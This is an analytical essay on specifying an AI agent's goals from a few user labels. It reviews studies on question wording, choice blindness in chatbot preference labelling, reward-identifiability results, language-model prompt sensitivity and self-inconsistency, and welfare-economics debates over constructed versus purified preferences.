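The first row is the most striking because nobody told these participants to use the numbers on the screen. Displaying regret may have helped them by doing a difficult calculation for them, but that can't explain the effect of displaying partial return, which ignores the rest of the journey. The participants knew that the van was meant to score as many points as possible, but seeing a score made them more likely to follow a rule that can conflict with that goal. A developer would already need to know the user's reward function to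 display these numbers, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treat the experiment as a proof of concept.

The training results are less informative about suggestibility because the researchers told people which rule to follow, corrected them during practice and then asked, for example, which path had "the highest score so far". Following those instructions doesn't show that anyone's own view had changed. On a scale from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"), people trained to use partial return rated that rule 4.2 on average, while those trained to use regret rated theirs 6.3. The first group's labels would have appeared consistent in a reward model's training data, even though people had doubts about the rule they used to produce them.

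Changing the wording had a smaller effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of the control question, "Which path do you prefer?", raised agreement with partial return by about 10 percentage points. Asking which path "reflects better decision-making" made no clear difference, perhaps because people were already comparing paths that way. Each question went to a different group of only nine people. The significance test for agreement also treated each person's roughly 50 choices as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

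People had good reason to answer a question about immediate outcomes differently from one about preferences, because the two aren't equivalent. A few-shot specification can go wrong if the designers and the user understand a question differently. For example, an Ultimatum Game user might label a rejection "no" because she disliked the offer. Her cut-off for acceptable offers would be the same, but the agent would learn the opposite of what she meant.

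Designers can't always predict which way a question will shift people's answers. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to random places, the researchers used a question meant to make people consider where the van ended up, even when that was due to luck. The question moved people's answers significantly closer to the regret rule, but not significantly closer to the rule it was meant to favor.

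Steering can also make a specification more accurate. A learning algorithm has to assume a rule connecting people's choices to their goals. In the original game, both reworded questions led to reward functions that more often produced near-perfect play, as long as the algorithm assumed the rule that each question was meant to encourage.

### A check that found no shift

The best evidence that questions don't change preferences comes from Li and colleagues, who had GPT-4 interview people about what they wanted. To check whether the interviews changed people's minds, they compared the people interviewed with others who had written their own descriptions of their preferences. For each test case, such as whether it is ethical to steal bread in a particular situation, they calculated the share of each group that answered "yes". The shares were generally close, and they concluded that the interviews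 had not influenced people's judgements.

This is reasonable evidence that GPT-4's questions didn't push answers strongly in one direction. If they had made most people more tolerant of theft, the interviewed participants should have said "yes" more often across many of the cases. Smaller effects could have gone unnoticed because the study had only 20 to 30 people for each method and subject. In a group of 25, a share near 50 percent can be 20 points too high or too low by chance.

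The comparison can also miss large changes in individuals. Suppose that 40 out of 100 people would say "yes" without an interview, and that the interview changes 15 of them to "no" and 15 of the others to "yes". The share saying "yes" is still 40 percent, although 30 people have changed their answers. Up to 80 people could change their answers without affecting the share, if all 40 switched to "no" and 40 others switched to "yes".

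Such opposite effects are plausible. A question about hungry families might make one person more sympathetic to the thief and remind another of a struggling shopkeeper. The interview would then have shaped both people's specifications, but the group averages would look the same as before.

Both groups had also specified their preferences before the test. If specifying a preference changes it, this could have affected both groups equally. To detect individual changes, Li and colleagues would have had to ask people about the same cases before and after the interview. They would also have needed a group that answered twice without an interview, because people change some of their answers anyway.

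One of their participants wrote that addresses should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but then accepted a ".edu" address. The participant may have forgotten to mention ".edu", or may have intended a strict rule and abandoned it when a harmless-looking address broke it.

A model given only the written rule would reject the address, while one also given the label might accept it. On the discovery view, this is a good reason to collect examples as well as descriptions. On the creation view, the order in which they are collected also matters, because a participant who had already accepted ".edu" might never have written the stricter rule.

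### How much the model relies on explanations

In many few-shot specifications, the user is also asked to explain her labels, and the explanation can matter more than the label. When Kwon and colleagues removed the explanation from their single-example prompt for the Ultimatum Game, GPT-3's labeling accuracy fell by about 32 percent on average, and the trained agents' accuracy fell by about 29 percent.

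They found the same pattern in the negotiation game when they varied the prompt for the "stubborn" style. With the original prompt, GPT-3 labelled 97 percent of negotiations correctly. Its accuracy averaged 91 percent when they replaced "stubborn" with a synonym and 93 percent when they used different example negotiations. Changing the explanations reduced it to 79 percent. Some of these prompts had no explanations, but others had ones that a user might plausibly have given for the same labels. So two users who agreed on every label could end up with different agents because they justified their labels differently.

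The researchers wrote the explanations in these experiments themselves and knew the rule each one was supposed to convey, but a real user may not know her own rule. Examples appeal partly because she can judge a split without naming an exact cut-off. An explanation such as "$0.22 is less than $3" requires her to name one. If she only feels that $0.22 is insulting, she may choose $3 because it is a round number, and GPT-3 will apply that cut-off to every other split.

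The ten people in the pilot study did write their own explanations. But both agents each person rated had explanations in their prompts, so the ratings can't show how much the explanations helped or whether they were true.

### Whether people know why they chose

Psychologists have long doubted that people can reliably report the causes of their choices. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, describes an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published in 1977. People chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. Instead, they talked about supposed differences between the stockings.

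Those explanations must have been wrong, because there were no differences. But two negotiations usually do differ, so a user who says she preferred the more polite one may be right. The experiment shows that a person can give a sensible explanation that leaves out an important cause. If a user tends to approve of whichever example comes last, her explanations probably won't mention the order, and a language model that relies on them will attribute her labels to something else.

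In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested people's explanations more directly. They asked people to choose between two pictures of faces, sometimes secretly swapped the chosen picture for the other one, and then asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13 percent of the swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, they often gave detailed, confident reasons for a choice they had never made. The researchers called this failure to notice *choice blindness*.

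Wu repeated the experiment with the kind of comparison that developers use to train chatbots. Fifty people recruited online each read 20 pairs of short AI answers and picked the better one in each pair. After half of these choices, a new page showed one answer under a heading that said they had selected it, and asked them why. On four of those pages, the answer shown was the one they had rejected. The page didn't label the answer or show the alternative, so people could detect the swap only from the answer itself.

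Of the 200 swaps, 182 (91 percent) went unnoticed, and 39 of the 50 people noticed none of theirs. Wu used language models to sort the explanations, checked the results by hand and found four kinds:

| What the explanation was about | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 (9%) | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| The answer the person had really chosen | 69 (34.5%) | "It went into further details on what Columbus wanted to do" |
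| The answer the person had rejected | 42 (21%) | "It provides a clear list of steps" |
| Nothing specific | 71 (35.5%) | "Good response. I like it" |

One participant compared two answers about why people call Lucifer the morning star and picked the one that explained the link with the planet Venus. The page then displayed the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it for being "specific and accurate".

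### Forgetting an answer and having no preference

These results don't show that participants had no preferences, because a person can have good reasons for preferring one unfamiliar paragraph to another and soon forget which was which. Many of the pairs also seem to have been close in quality. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1 percent of the time, when guessing would have given 50 percent. If two answers seem about equally good, a person has less reason to notice that one has replaced the other.

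Wu's figures support this reply, although they suggest that attention was often a bigger problem than memory. The page appeared within about a second of the choice. In 69 of the 111 unnoticed swaps where the explanation was specific enough to trace (62 percent), people described the answer they had chosen while the other one was on the screen. They seem to have remembered their choice well enough to explain it, but not read the page carefully.

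The 91 percent figure may also include people who noticed but didn't object. Wu counted a swap as noticed only if the explanation explicitly mentioned it. In a questionnaire at the end, nine people who had never objected described what had happened. Some may have realised only when the questionnaire prompted them, but others may have decided that complaining wasn't worth the trouble in a paid online task.

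Wu thinks this distinction doesn't matter to a company that collects labels, because a person who stays silent produces the same corrupted data as one who is fooled. But nobody swaps the answers in ordinary labelling, so the company would record each person's original choice, and the experiment gives no reason to think that choice was wrong. Testing whether those choices reflected stable preferences would require showing people the same pairs again, which Wu suggests for future research.

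The reply defends the explanations less successfully. In 42 cases, people gave specific reasons that fitted the answer they had rejected. Some of these reasons may have been sincere praise, since a participant who narrowly preferred one answer could still like a clear list of steps in the other. But the list wasn't why she made her choice, and a language model given her explanation would learn to reward lists of steps.

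We don't know how often this happens without a swap. A user who explains a label right after giving it, with the example still in front of her, has a much easier task than Wu's participants did. But the experiment shows that people can convincingly explain a choice they didn't make, so a convincing explanation is weak evidence that a user chose a label for the reason she gives.

People seem more likely to notice that their answers have been changed when they care about the subject. Wu cites a study in which Hall and colleagues secretly reversed people's answers to questions about moral and political issues. People noticed between a third and a half of the reversals, several times the rate for faces or AI answers. This supports the idea that they have firmer views on such issues than on two unfamiliar paragraphs. But the reversals they missed are harder to explain by poor memory of unfamiliar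 text, because the answers were about their own principles.

### Whether an accepted swap changes later choices

If people had stable preferences, a false record of one choice might briefly confuse them but shouldn't affect what they choose next. Wu describes two earlier studies that found lasting effects. In a 2014 study by Johansson and colleagues, swapped choices between faces carried over into people's later choices. In a 2013 study by Hall and colleagues, secretly reversing people's answers about political issues shifted how they intended to vote. Wu didn't test for lasting effects with AI answers.

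These effects are hard to explain as forgetting. Someone who had only forgotten her choice could look at the faces again and pick the one she liked. She seems instead to have treated the record as information about her own taste. Another explanation, from query theory, is that defending a choice brings reasons for it to mind and makes opposing reasons harder to recall. Either way, the researchers' swap changed the preference, even though a secret swap isn't a relevant reason to change a vote. Wu reports the direction of these effects but not their size, so we can't tell from them how often the same thing would happen with labels for an agent.

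An AI system can create a false record of what a user wants without deceiving anyone. It could infer from three labelled negotiations that she likes stubborn agents, tell her so and ask her to confirm it. If the inference is wrong but plausible, she may accept it, explain why stubbornness is good and label the next examples to match. Her later labels would then agree with the system's description of her partly because she had read it. The experts who used Attune would have faced the same risk if any of its proposed criteria were wrong, since they rarely changed the list after first checking it.

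## How much of the learned goal comes from the model

A few labels usually fit several goals, even when the user's answers never change. The language model's own assumptions then determine which of those goals the agent learns.

### One label and four goals

Suppose that a proposer offers the Ultimatum Game user $20 out of $100, and she approves of rejecting it. Kwon and colleagues tested five goals in this game. Her label rules out only one of them, which is to reject unfair offers below $10 and accept all others. The remaining four goals agree about the $20 but not about other offers (taking "unfair" to mean less than half):

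| Goal | $20 of $100 | $40 of $100 | $50 of $100 | $400 of $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject anything under 30 percent | Reject | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Reject anything under 60 percent | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Reject unfair offers under $100 | Reject | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| Accept only equal splits | Reject | Reject | Accept | Reject |

If her goal is one of these four, labels for the other three offers would identify it. But she doesn't know which goals the model is choosing between, so she has no reason to pick those offers. She could label fifty offers, all below $50 from a $100 pot, and still not distinguish between the last three goals.

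Kwon and colleagues' test had a gap of this kind. When the goal was to accept only equal splits, both the language model and the supervised baseline labelled every test offer correctly. But the researchers generated the offers at random, and random offers are almost never exactly equal, so a model that approved of every rejection would probably have scored just as well.

Bayes' rule shows what decides between the goals that remain. If the user makes no mistakes, all four predict her label with certainty, so the label can't favour one over another. Here are two models with different priors, before and after they receive it:

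| Goal | Model A: before | Model A: after | Model B: before | Model B: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject anything under 30 percent | 48% | 60% | 16% | 20% |
| Reject anything under 60 percent | 8% | 10% | 16% | 20% |
| Reject unfair offers under $100 | 8% | 10% | 8% | 10% |
| Accept only equal splits | 16% | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| Reject unfair offers under $10 | 20% | 0% | 20% | 0% |

Model A initially assigned the 30 percent rule three times the probability of the equal-split rule, and that ratio has not changed. When the agent later rejects $40 out of $100, Model A assigns a 40 percent chance that the user would approve, and Model B assigns 80 percent. If each model gives its more probable answer, the agent receives a reward of 0 from Model A and 1 from Model B. An agent trained with Model A will therefore learn to accept $40, and one trained with Model B will learn to reject it, even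 though both models were given the same label.

### What unlimited data would settle

More labels would narrow the choice, but some ambiguity can remain however many there are. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell called this degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain someone's behaviour. Even if the person always behaves optimally and the algorithm knows what they would do in every situation, many reward functions fit. The extreme case is a reward of zero for everything, which makes all behaviour equally good.

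Some ambiguity is harmless; for example, doubling every reward doesn't change what an agent should do. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which reward functions can't be distinguished using various kinds of data, even with infinitely many examples. In their framework, the ambiguity matters only if reward functions that fit the data equally well lead to different behaviour. They usually lead to the same behaviour if the agent learns and acts in the same environment and finds the best behaviour there.

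Error-free comparisons are an exception. Suppose that a user always prefers a 10-point deal to a 6-point deal, and a 6-point deal to no deal. Her ranking doesn't show whether the agent should take 6 points or hold out for an even chance of 10 points or nothing. She would reveal more if she made mistakes, provided they followed the Bradley–Terry formula. If she picked 10 points over 6 only 73 percent of the time, but 6 points over no deal 95 percent of the time, then 10 points would be worth one unit of value more than 6, and 6 points would be worth three units more than no deal. The agent should then take the 6 points. However, a researcher would have to repeat each comparison many times to measure those percentages, and a few-shot specification usually contains each comparison only once.

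A change of environment causes more trouble. Suppose that during training, a blunt demand makes the other negotiator give in half the time and walk out half the time. An algorithm that learns from an expert negotiator's behaviour can infer at most the demand's average reward. A reward of 10 for a concession and −10 for a walkout has the same average as a reward of zero for both, so the algorithm can't distinguish them. If a new partner always walks out, the demand earns −10 under the first reward and zero under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that data of this kind leave the reward essentially unconstrained wherever the new environment responds differently to the agent's actions. If the new environment consists mostly of unfamiliar situations, the learned reward will depend mainly on the algorithm's built-in assumptions.

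Labelled examples have an advantage here because a user can label a concession and a walkout separately. Variety helps too. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show that observing someone pursue the same goal in two sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity about that goal, if she chooses partly at random in a particular way. The Ultimatum user provides similar variety when she labels offers from a $100 pot and a $1,000 pot, but her goal has to be the same for both. If she works out a new preference when she sees the larger pot, her labels describe two goals, and combining them could produce a third that she never held.

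Results like these describe the best case for a few-shot specification. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real datasets are finite and often small, and that people rarely choose exactly as an algorithm assumes.

### When the user might be making mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider what happens if the algorithm doesn't know how rational a person is. They describe her as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns what she wants into what she does:

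behaviour = p(R).

An observer can see only the behaviour, and any reward function can produce it when combined with a suitable planner. For example, there are at least three explanations for why someone turned down $20:

- She wants fair treatment and acts sensibly to get it.
- She wants as much money as possible but lost her temper.
- She wants unfair treatment and always does the opposite of what would get it.

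The third explanation is absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simpler explanations doesn't exclude it if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Turning the first explanation into the third only requires reversing the reward and the planner, which adds almost nothing to the program. An even simpler explanation is that she wants nothing and just happens to behave as she does.

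A realistic explanation, by contrast, has to describe a person's biases in detail. To work out how much a student in Ariely and colleagues' experiment valued a keyboard, an algorithm would need to know how much the student's social security number had changed the price they offered. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that realistic explanations are therefore more complex than the absurd ones, though they offer this as a conjecture. More observation can't help the algorithm choose between the explanations, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that it predicts the person's behaviour perfectly.

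*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about this result, compares it to having two physical theories that make identical predictions. No data could change the theories' relative probability, but this wouldn't matter because a physicist could use either. The difference does matter for an agent acting on someone's behalf, which should treat a person who wants fair offers very differently from one who wants unfair offers.

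Labels are better evidence than behaviour, because the user gives them to communicate what she wants. But a label that doesn't fit the others raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose she approves of rejecting nine offers below $30 from a $100 pot but disapproves of rejecting a tenth offer, of $25. She may have clicked the wrong button, or she may have a reason to accept $25. Her labels aren't enough to tell which, so the model has to rely on assumptions about how often people make mistakes and what exceptions they tend to make.

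### Why the model needs assumptions about people

People can work out what others want, and often reach the same conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions, not learned from observation, about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions* and think a few might be enough for an algorithm to learn the rest from data.

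The best reply to the worry that the model supplies too much of the goal is that a user expects it to apply common sense to her examples, as she would expect of anyone she delegates to. If she says that rejecting $20 was right, a model with no expectations about people couldn't use that label to judge $19. Language models have probably picked up many of the assumptions that people share, because they learn from huge amounts of text in which people explain, excuse and criticise one another's choices.

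An experiment by Kwon and colleagues shows how much the outcome can depend on the model. They repeated the negotiation task with GPT-2, which is about a hundredth the size of GPT-3. The share of correct rewards fell from 90 to about 75 percent, and the share of correct agent behaviour from 80 to about 31 percent. The supervised baseline, which had no prior knowledge of people, did about as well as GPT-2 at training agents. GPT-2 may also have been worse at following the negotiations, so its assumptions about people may not explain the whole difference.

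Even a good prior is wrong about users it doesn't describe. Suppose that 60 percent of users who reject $20 follow the 30 percent rule, as Model A's prior predicts. Model A will then be right about more of these users than a model whose prior favours any other goal, but it will be wrong about the other 40 percent until they provide more labels.

### Different wording, examples and order

A model's interpretation also changes with prompt details that a user would probably consider unimportant. In Kwon and colleagues' tests of the "stubborn" negotiating style, changing the explanations made wrong rewards seven times as common, while changing the keyword or the example negotiations did less harm.

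The replacement keywords were "headstrong", "obstinate" and the rare word "froward". A user could easily have picked either of the first two to describe the same style. One of the replacement sets of examples contained only negotiations that showed stubbornness, and another contained only negotiations that didn't. A learner given only the labels in either set would have little reason to give a new negotiation the opposite label. Average accuracy still stayed at 93 percent, which suggests that GPT-3 got much of the goal from the word "stubborn" and the explanations.

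Kwon and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 could be quite robust to changes in the prompt, because it beat the supervised baseline with every prompt. But the baseline was right only 58 percent of the time, and they tested only one style, with three labelled negotiations.

Researchers have since studied examples in prompts more systematically, mostly on tasks with known right answers. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 15 language models on tasks such as sorting news articles by topic and solving maths problems. For each task, they made ten sets of examples and put each set in ten different orders. A model's accuracy varied almost as much when they reordered the same examples (a standard deviation of about 2.0 percentage points) as when they used different ones (about 2.3).

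These effects are small compared with earlier findings. *Order Matters* cites a 2021 study in which reordering the examples alone could shift GPT-3's accuracy by tens of percentage points. Larger models also tended to vary less. In the Qwen2.5 family, the effect of order fell from 2.2 points in the smallest model to 1.2 in the largest. But the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 varied more than the 1-billion version, and GPT-5 Nano, a small commercial model, was more sensitive to the order of examples than to the choice of them.

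Average accuracy can also hide differences that matter to a user. If a model labels 90 percent of cases correctly with each of two orders, the two sets of labels could still disagree on up to 20 percent of cases. Li, Wang and colleagues could find a nearly optimal order for each task, but they needed about 250 more labelled examples, which a user who has labelled three negotiations doesn't have. The best order for one set of maths problems was also no better than average for another.

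Correctly labelled examples can make a model less accurate. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave language models 32 example sentences labelled as positive or negative in sentiment. They replaced some of these with sentences such as "I can't say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful", correctly labelled as negative. The more of these replacements they included, the worse the models did on ordinary sentences, with the largest drops in smaller models. Some models did worse than with no examples at all.

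Qiu and colleagues think that examples also affect what a model expects new cases to look like. They chose sentences that were likely to mislead, so ordinary examples should do less harm. But a well-meaning few-shot user might also choose misleading examples. If she finds most offers easy to judge, she might label only the tricky ones, such as low offers from a close friend, and leave the model with a poor idea of what she wants from strangers.

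### Making the labels count

Reward models that take a user's past comparisons as context have a more basic problem. As Wang and colleagues found, swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels changed only about 14 percent of their correct predictions. The researchers also tried simple changes to the prompt, which didn't help. They then developed a method that writes the labels into the model itself, through what they call *test-time training*:

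1. The model processes a pair of answers that the user has compared.
2. A small set of its weights changes so that answers resembling the chosen one score higher and answers resembling the rejected one score lower.
3. After all the pairs, the model uses the changed weights to score new answers for that user.

This makes it possible to separate the model's contribution from the user's. Suppose that the unchanged model gives answer A a lead of M points over answer B, and that the user's labels change this lead by D points. Wang and colleagues prove, for a simplified version of the model, that swapping all the labels reverses the change exactly:

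lead with the real labels = M + D
lead with the swapped labels = M − D

If M is 2 and D is −3, the model predicts B with the real labels and A with the swapped ones. If D is only −1, it predicts A either way. The swap changes the prediction only when the user's labels outweigh the model's initial bias. With the new method, swapping the labels changed about 78 percent of correct predictions, and the smaller of the two models tested improved from 53 to 75 percent accuracy on one benchmark.

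A higher percentage isn't always better. If one answer is plainly wrong, most people would reject it whatever their other tastes, so the prediction should stay the same after the swap. Such shared tastes mattered little in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, because its users were artificial and a model that treated them all alike did no better than guessing. For real users, such as the PRISM participants, shared tastes accounted for most of a reward model's accuracy. Wang and colleagues also tested only two models, with about 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters, so it is unclear how far their results apply to larger ones.

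### Language models that contradict themselves

People often choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. Language models make similar reversals when they answer on a user's behalf. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, a short description of someone's preferences about flights, apartments or hotel rooms. They asked the models for the most the person would pay for a single option. They also showed the models two options with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent.

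The answers should be consistent with each other. Suppose a model estimates that the person would pay up to $500 for room A, which costs $400, and up to $450 for room B, which costs $380. Room A is then a better deal by $30, so room B should have to become $30 cheaper to match it. If the model's answer is instead that room B could cost $20 more, it has reversed the preference.

Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and compared the averages, so that random variation would mostly cancel out. Depending on the model, the two methods gave detectably different answers in 42 to 88 percent of the 48 comparisons. Most of these differences affected only the size of the preference. The preference clearly reversed in 2 percent of comparisons for GPT-5.5 and 12.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, the highest rate among the six models.

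The description of the person stayed the same, so these contradictions came entirely from the models. Two designers who each build a reward from a different type of question may therefore train different agents, even if the user gave both the same information. Asking the model more times won't help, because the average answers conflict. Ford and colleagues collected no human answers, so their results can't show which type of question comes closer to what people want, or whether people would have been more consistent.

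The less a user provides, the more the model has to add. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model turns a short description, such as "I'm a novice Python student", into a detailed profile of what kinds of questions the user would ask and how she would judge the answers. The system then rewrites standard programming problems to suit her, and language models compare two AI systems' answers from her point of view.

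For the beginner's profile, GPT-5.1 won only 3 percent of comparisons with GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open model, on the original problems. It won 77 percent when the problems were personalised, but only 6 percent when they were rewritten without personalisation. The increase may reflect what beginners need, since they do ask different questions from experts. But GPT-5.1 also helped to write the personalised problems and was one of the judges, so its own assumptions about beginners may have raised its win rate.

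### Whether unusual users become typical ones

A prior that helps most users can work against those with rare preferences. Suppose that 98 percent of users have one goal and 2 percent have another, and that the two goals imply opposite labels for three examples. Suppose also that each label has an 80 percent chance of being right, as the retest of chatbot answers suggested. Each label that fits the rare goal then makes it four times as likely relative to the common one:

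| Labels that fit the rare goal | Probability that the user has the rare goal |
|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 0.5% |
| 2 of 3 | 7.5% |
| 3 of 3 | 57% |

A model that picks the more probable goal will choose the rare one only if all three labels support it. A user with the rare goal will label all three correctly about 51 percent of the time, so she has roughly an even chance of getting an agent that pursues her goal, compared with 99 percent for a user with the common goal. The model's overall accuracy is 98 percent, which doesn't show how badly it serves users with the rare goal. Its choice is still the correct inference, because when two of three labels point to the rare goal, the user is far more likely to have the common goal and to have mislabeled two examples.

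On Ma and colleagues' benchmark, the best reward models picked the right answer 70 to 75 percent of the time without any information about the user. When given the user's actual criteria, they were right 98 to 99 percent of the time. The gap gives an idea of how much a model has to learn from the individual. So models can apply unusual criteria once they have them, and the difficulty is working them out from examples.

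Researchers have begun to measure whether models' errors favour popular preferences. *Group Preference Collapse in Personalized Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) counts the cases in which a model wrongly attributes to a user a preference more popular than the user's own. It does not count errors towards equally popular or less popular preferences. A model that guessed at random would also make some errors towards more popular preferences, so a high count is evidence of a bias towards the majority only if errors towards less popular preferences are rarer than chance would predict.

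Another approach is to compare accuracy for users with common and rare preferences. *PAFO* (2026) calculates how often other users agree with each simulated user's preferences, and treats the 15 percent of users with the least agreement as a minority. The reward model in *P-GenRM* (2026) sorts users' preferences into groups of very different sizes. Its accuracy was 65.3 percent when every prediction counted equally and 65.2 percent when every group counted equally, so on average it was about as accurate for small groups as for large ones.

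However, belonging to a small group is different from fitting no group. A user who rejects low offers from strangers but accepts anything from a friend might be placed in the closest group, and the model's errors about her would be hidden in the group's average. The Ultimatum users most at risk are those whose goal isn't among the model's candidates, and comparing the groups can't identify them.

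## Whether a constructed preference can still be the user's goal

Even if a model read every label correctly, some users would have formed their preferences while labelling. Two questions are easy to confuse when deciding whether an agent should follow such a preference: whether it existed before anyone asked about it, and whether it has authority now, so that someone acting for the user ought to follow it.

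How long someone has held a preference doesn't settle whether it is her own goal. A person who has never thought about organ donation may read a leaflet in a waiting room, think it over and sign up. That preference is hers, even though she formed it ten minutes ago. Someone else may have given in to pushy people all her life and wish that she didn't. She would be dismayed if an agent acted on her preference for avoiding conflict.

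A harder case is a user who wants an agent to negotiate her salary and reads some sample negotiations to help her choose its style. Her set happens to include several timid applicants who settled for too little, so she asks for a stubborn agent. If she had read a set with several pushy applicants who annoyed their future managers, she would have asked for a polite one. Neither set is misleading, and she already knew about both risks, so the samples only affected which one she had in mind.

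If the user would call the choice of samples irrelevant, then the samples created her specification. But the agent still has to negotiate, and economists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what should guide the agent.

### Removing the mistakes

Behavioural welfare economics is the study of what is good for people whose choices are inconsistent. Many economists in this field treat the inconsistencies as mistakes and try to work out what a person would have chosen without them. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this *preference purification*.

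Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe a version for professionals who decide on a client's behalf, such as a physician with an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about hypothetical treatments, but the answers conflict. The physician estimates how much the patient's answers distort probabilities and exaggerate losses, removes both effects from the model of the patient's preferences, and uses the corrected model to choose a treatment. An agent that negotiates for an absent user is in a similar position.

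Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a more cautious method that doesn't assume any hidden true preferences. They describe each choice by the set of available options, X, and an *ancillary condition*, d. This is a feature of the situation that may affect what a person chooses, but that someone deciding for her shouldn't treat as relevant. If C(X, d) is the set of options she would be willing to choose, then she unambiguously chooses x over y when

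y is not in C(X, d) for any (X, d) in which both x and y are available.

In other words, she never chooses y when she could have x.

Bernheim and Rangel suggest identifying ancillary conditions by asking what changes when someone else makes the decision. A red car is red whoever picks it, so its colour is part of the option. The sample negotiations affect only how the user chooses and play no part in the later salary talks, so they are an ancillary condition.

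Suppose she could also choose a compliant agent, which accepts the first offer, but she rejects it whichever samples she reads. Then she unambiguously chooses both the stubborn and the polite agent over the compliant one, but her choices don't rank those two against each other.

The method can give more detailed guidance about amounts of money. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bernheim (2016) considers someone for whom the lowest price she would accept for an object varies from $3 to $5 depending on how the choice is presented, and concludes that owning it is worth between $3 and $5 to her. Similarly, suppose our user would give up at most $500 of her annual salary for a friendly negotiation after reading about the timid applicants, and at most $2,000 after reading about the pushy ones. The agent may then give up $300 for goodwill but not $3,000. Her choices don't settle whether it may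 give up $1,000.

Bernheim and Rangel would discard a choice if there were evidence that the person had misunderstood her options. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who step into traffic because they looked the wrong way, not because they want to be hit. If the first set of samples had convinced our user that stubborn applicants always get the job, her request for a stubborn agent would be suspect too, and we would go by her choice of the polite agent. But she understood her options both times, so both choices count.

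This approach doesn't require preferences to exist in advance. Bernheim says the idea of constructed preference "for me has the greater ring of truth" and calls true preferences fictions. On this account, a constructed judgement deserves deference if the person understood the options and made the judgement for a purpose that matches the adviser's.

The second condition matters for few-shot specifications. A user who marks a sample negotiation as "good" may mean that it was pleasant to read, not that she wants an agent to negotiate her salary that way.

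The method's weakness is that it gives no answer where the agent most needs one. A reward function has to score both the stubborn and the polite negotiation, even if the polite one costs $1,000. Equal scores would mean that a one-dollar difference should determine which one she chooses. But after reading about the timid applicants, she would still refuse the polite one if it cost $999.

Asking in more ways can't resolve the conflict either, because new answers can add exceptions to the rule that she never chooses y over x but can't remove any. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that counting every conceivable situation might leave too little agreement to guide anyone. Someone therefore has to decide which situations count, and analysts may disagree.

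### Doubts about an error-free chooser

Infante and colleagues think that preference purification wrongly treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts its choices. Economists who take this view explain the distortions, but they don't explain how the inner agent reasons or why its preferences would be consistent.

Their main argument is a thought experiment. In a cafeteria, Joe chooses whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner has the same tastes and feelings as Joe, but also has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly how the cake would taste and what the fruit would do for his health. Yet these facts may not settle which is better, all things considered. If they don't, he will still feel drawn to whichever food is at the front, and following that feeling violates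 no principle of reasoning. His choices can therefore be as inconsistent as Joe's, even though he makes no mistakes.

The same may be true of our user. Even if she perfectly remembered every salary negotiation she had heard about, she might still not know how much money goodwill is worth to her. If so, an agent can't find her real preference by removing errors.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. Many households pay more than they need to for the same energy, and it is reasonable to assume they would rather pay less. An Ultimatum Game user who labels a rejection "no" because she misread the question has made a similar mistake, and correcting it doesn't require a theory of her inner self. But there is no comparable standard for deciding between stubbornness and politeness.

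They suggest looking for a standard that respects people's choices without referring to the preferences behind them, such as Sugden's *opportunity criterion*. They compare citizens to clients and public officials to their representatives. Clients may know that their choices depend on context and still want their representatives to respect those choices. On this view, the AI agent should offer our user every style and let her switch whenever she likes. If she reads more samples and changes her mind, the agent should follow her new choice without asking which one was real.

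This works well for a cafeteria, where Joe can choose again tomorrow, but less well for an agent. People delegate partly to avoid making every choice themselves, and our user can't reopen the talks once the agent has accepted an offer. Somebody also has to decide which samples she sees first. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler made the same point about the cafeteria, where the director has to put something at the front of the counter.

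Other researchers think the criticism goes too far. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, takes Sugden's objections to hidden preferences seriously but concludes that they neither defeat Bernheim and Rangel's framework nor justify Sugden's more radical alternative. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification itself, arguing that economists can do without an inner rational agent if they rely on structural rationality, which concerns how well a person's attitudes fit together. But our user could make her attitudes fit together by settling on either style, so the agent may not be able to tell from this standard which one to adopt.

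Infante and colleagues would accept a modest form of purification, which they call *regularisation*. A professional may tidy up a client's conflicting answers to get a usable model, as long as nobody mistakes the result for a preference the client had all along. For example, a designer could give the agent a number to work with by setting the price of goodwill at $1,250, halfway between the user's two limits. The designer could then honestly tell the user that this price was a compromise.

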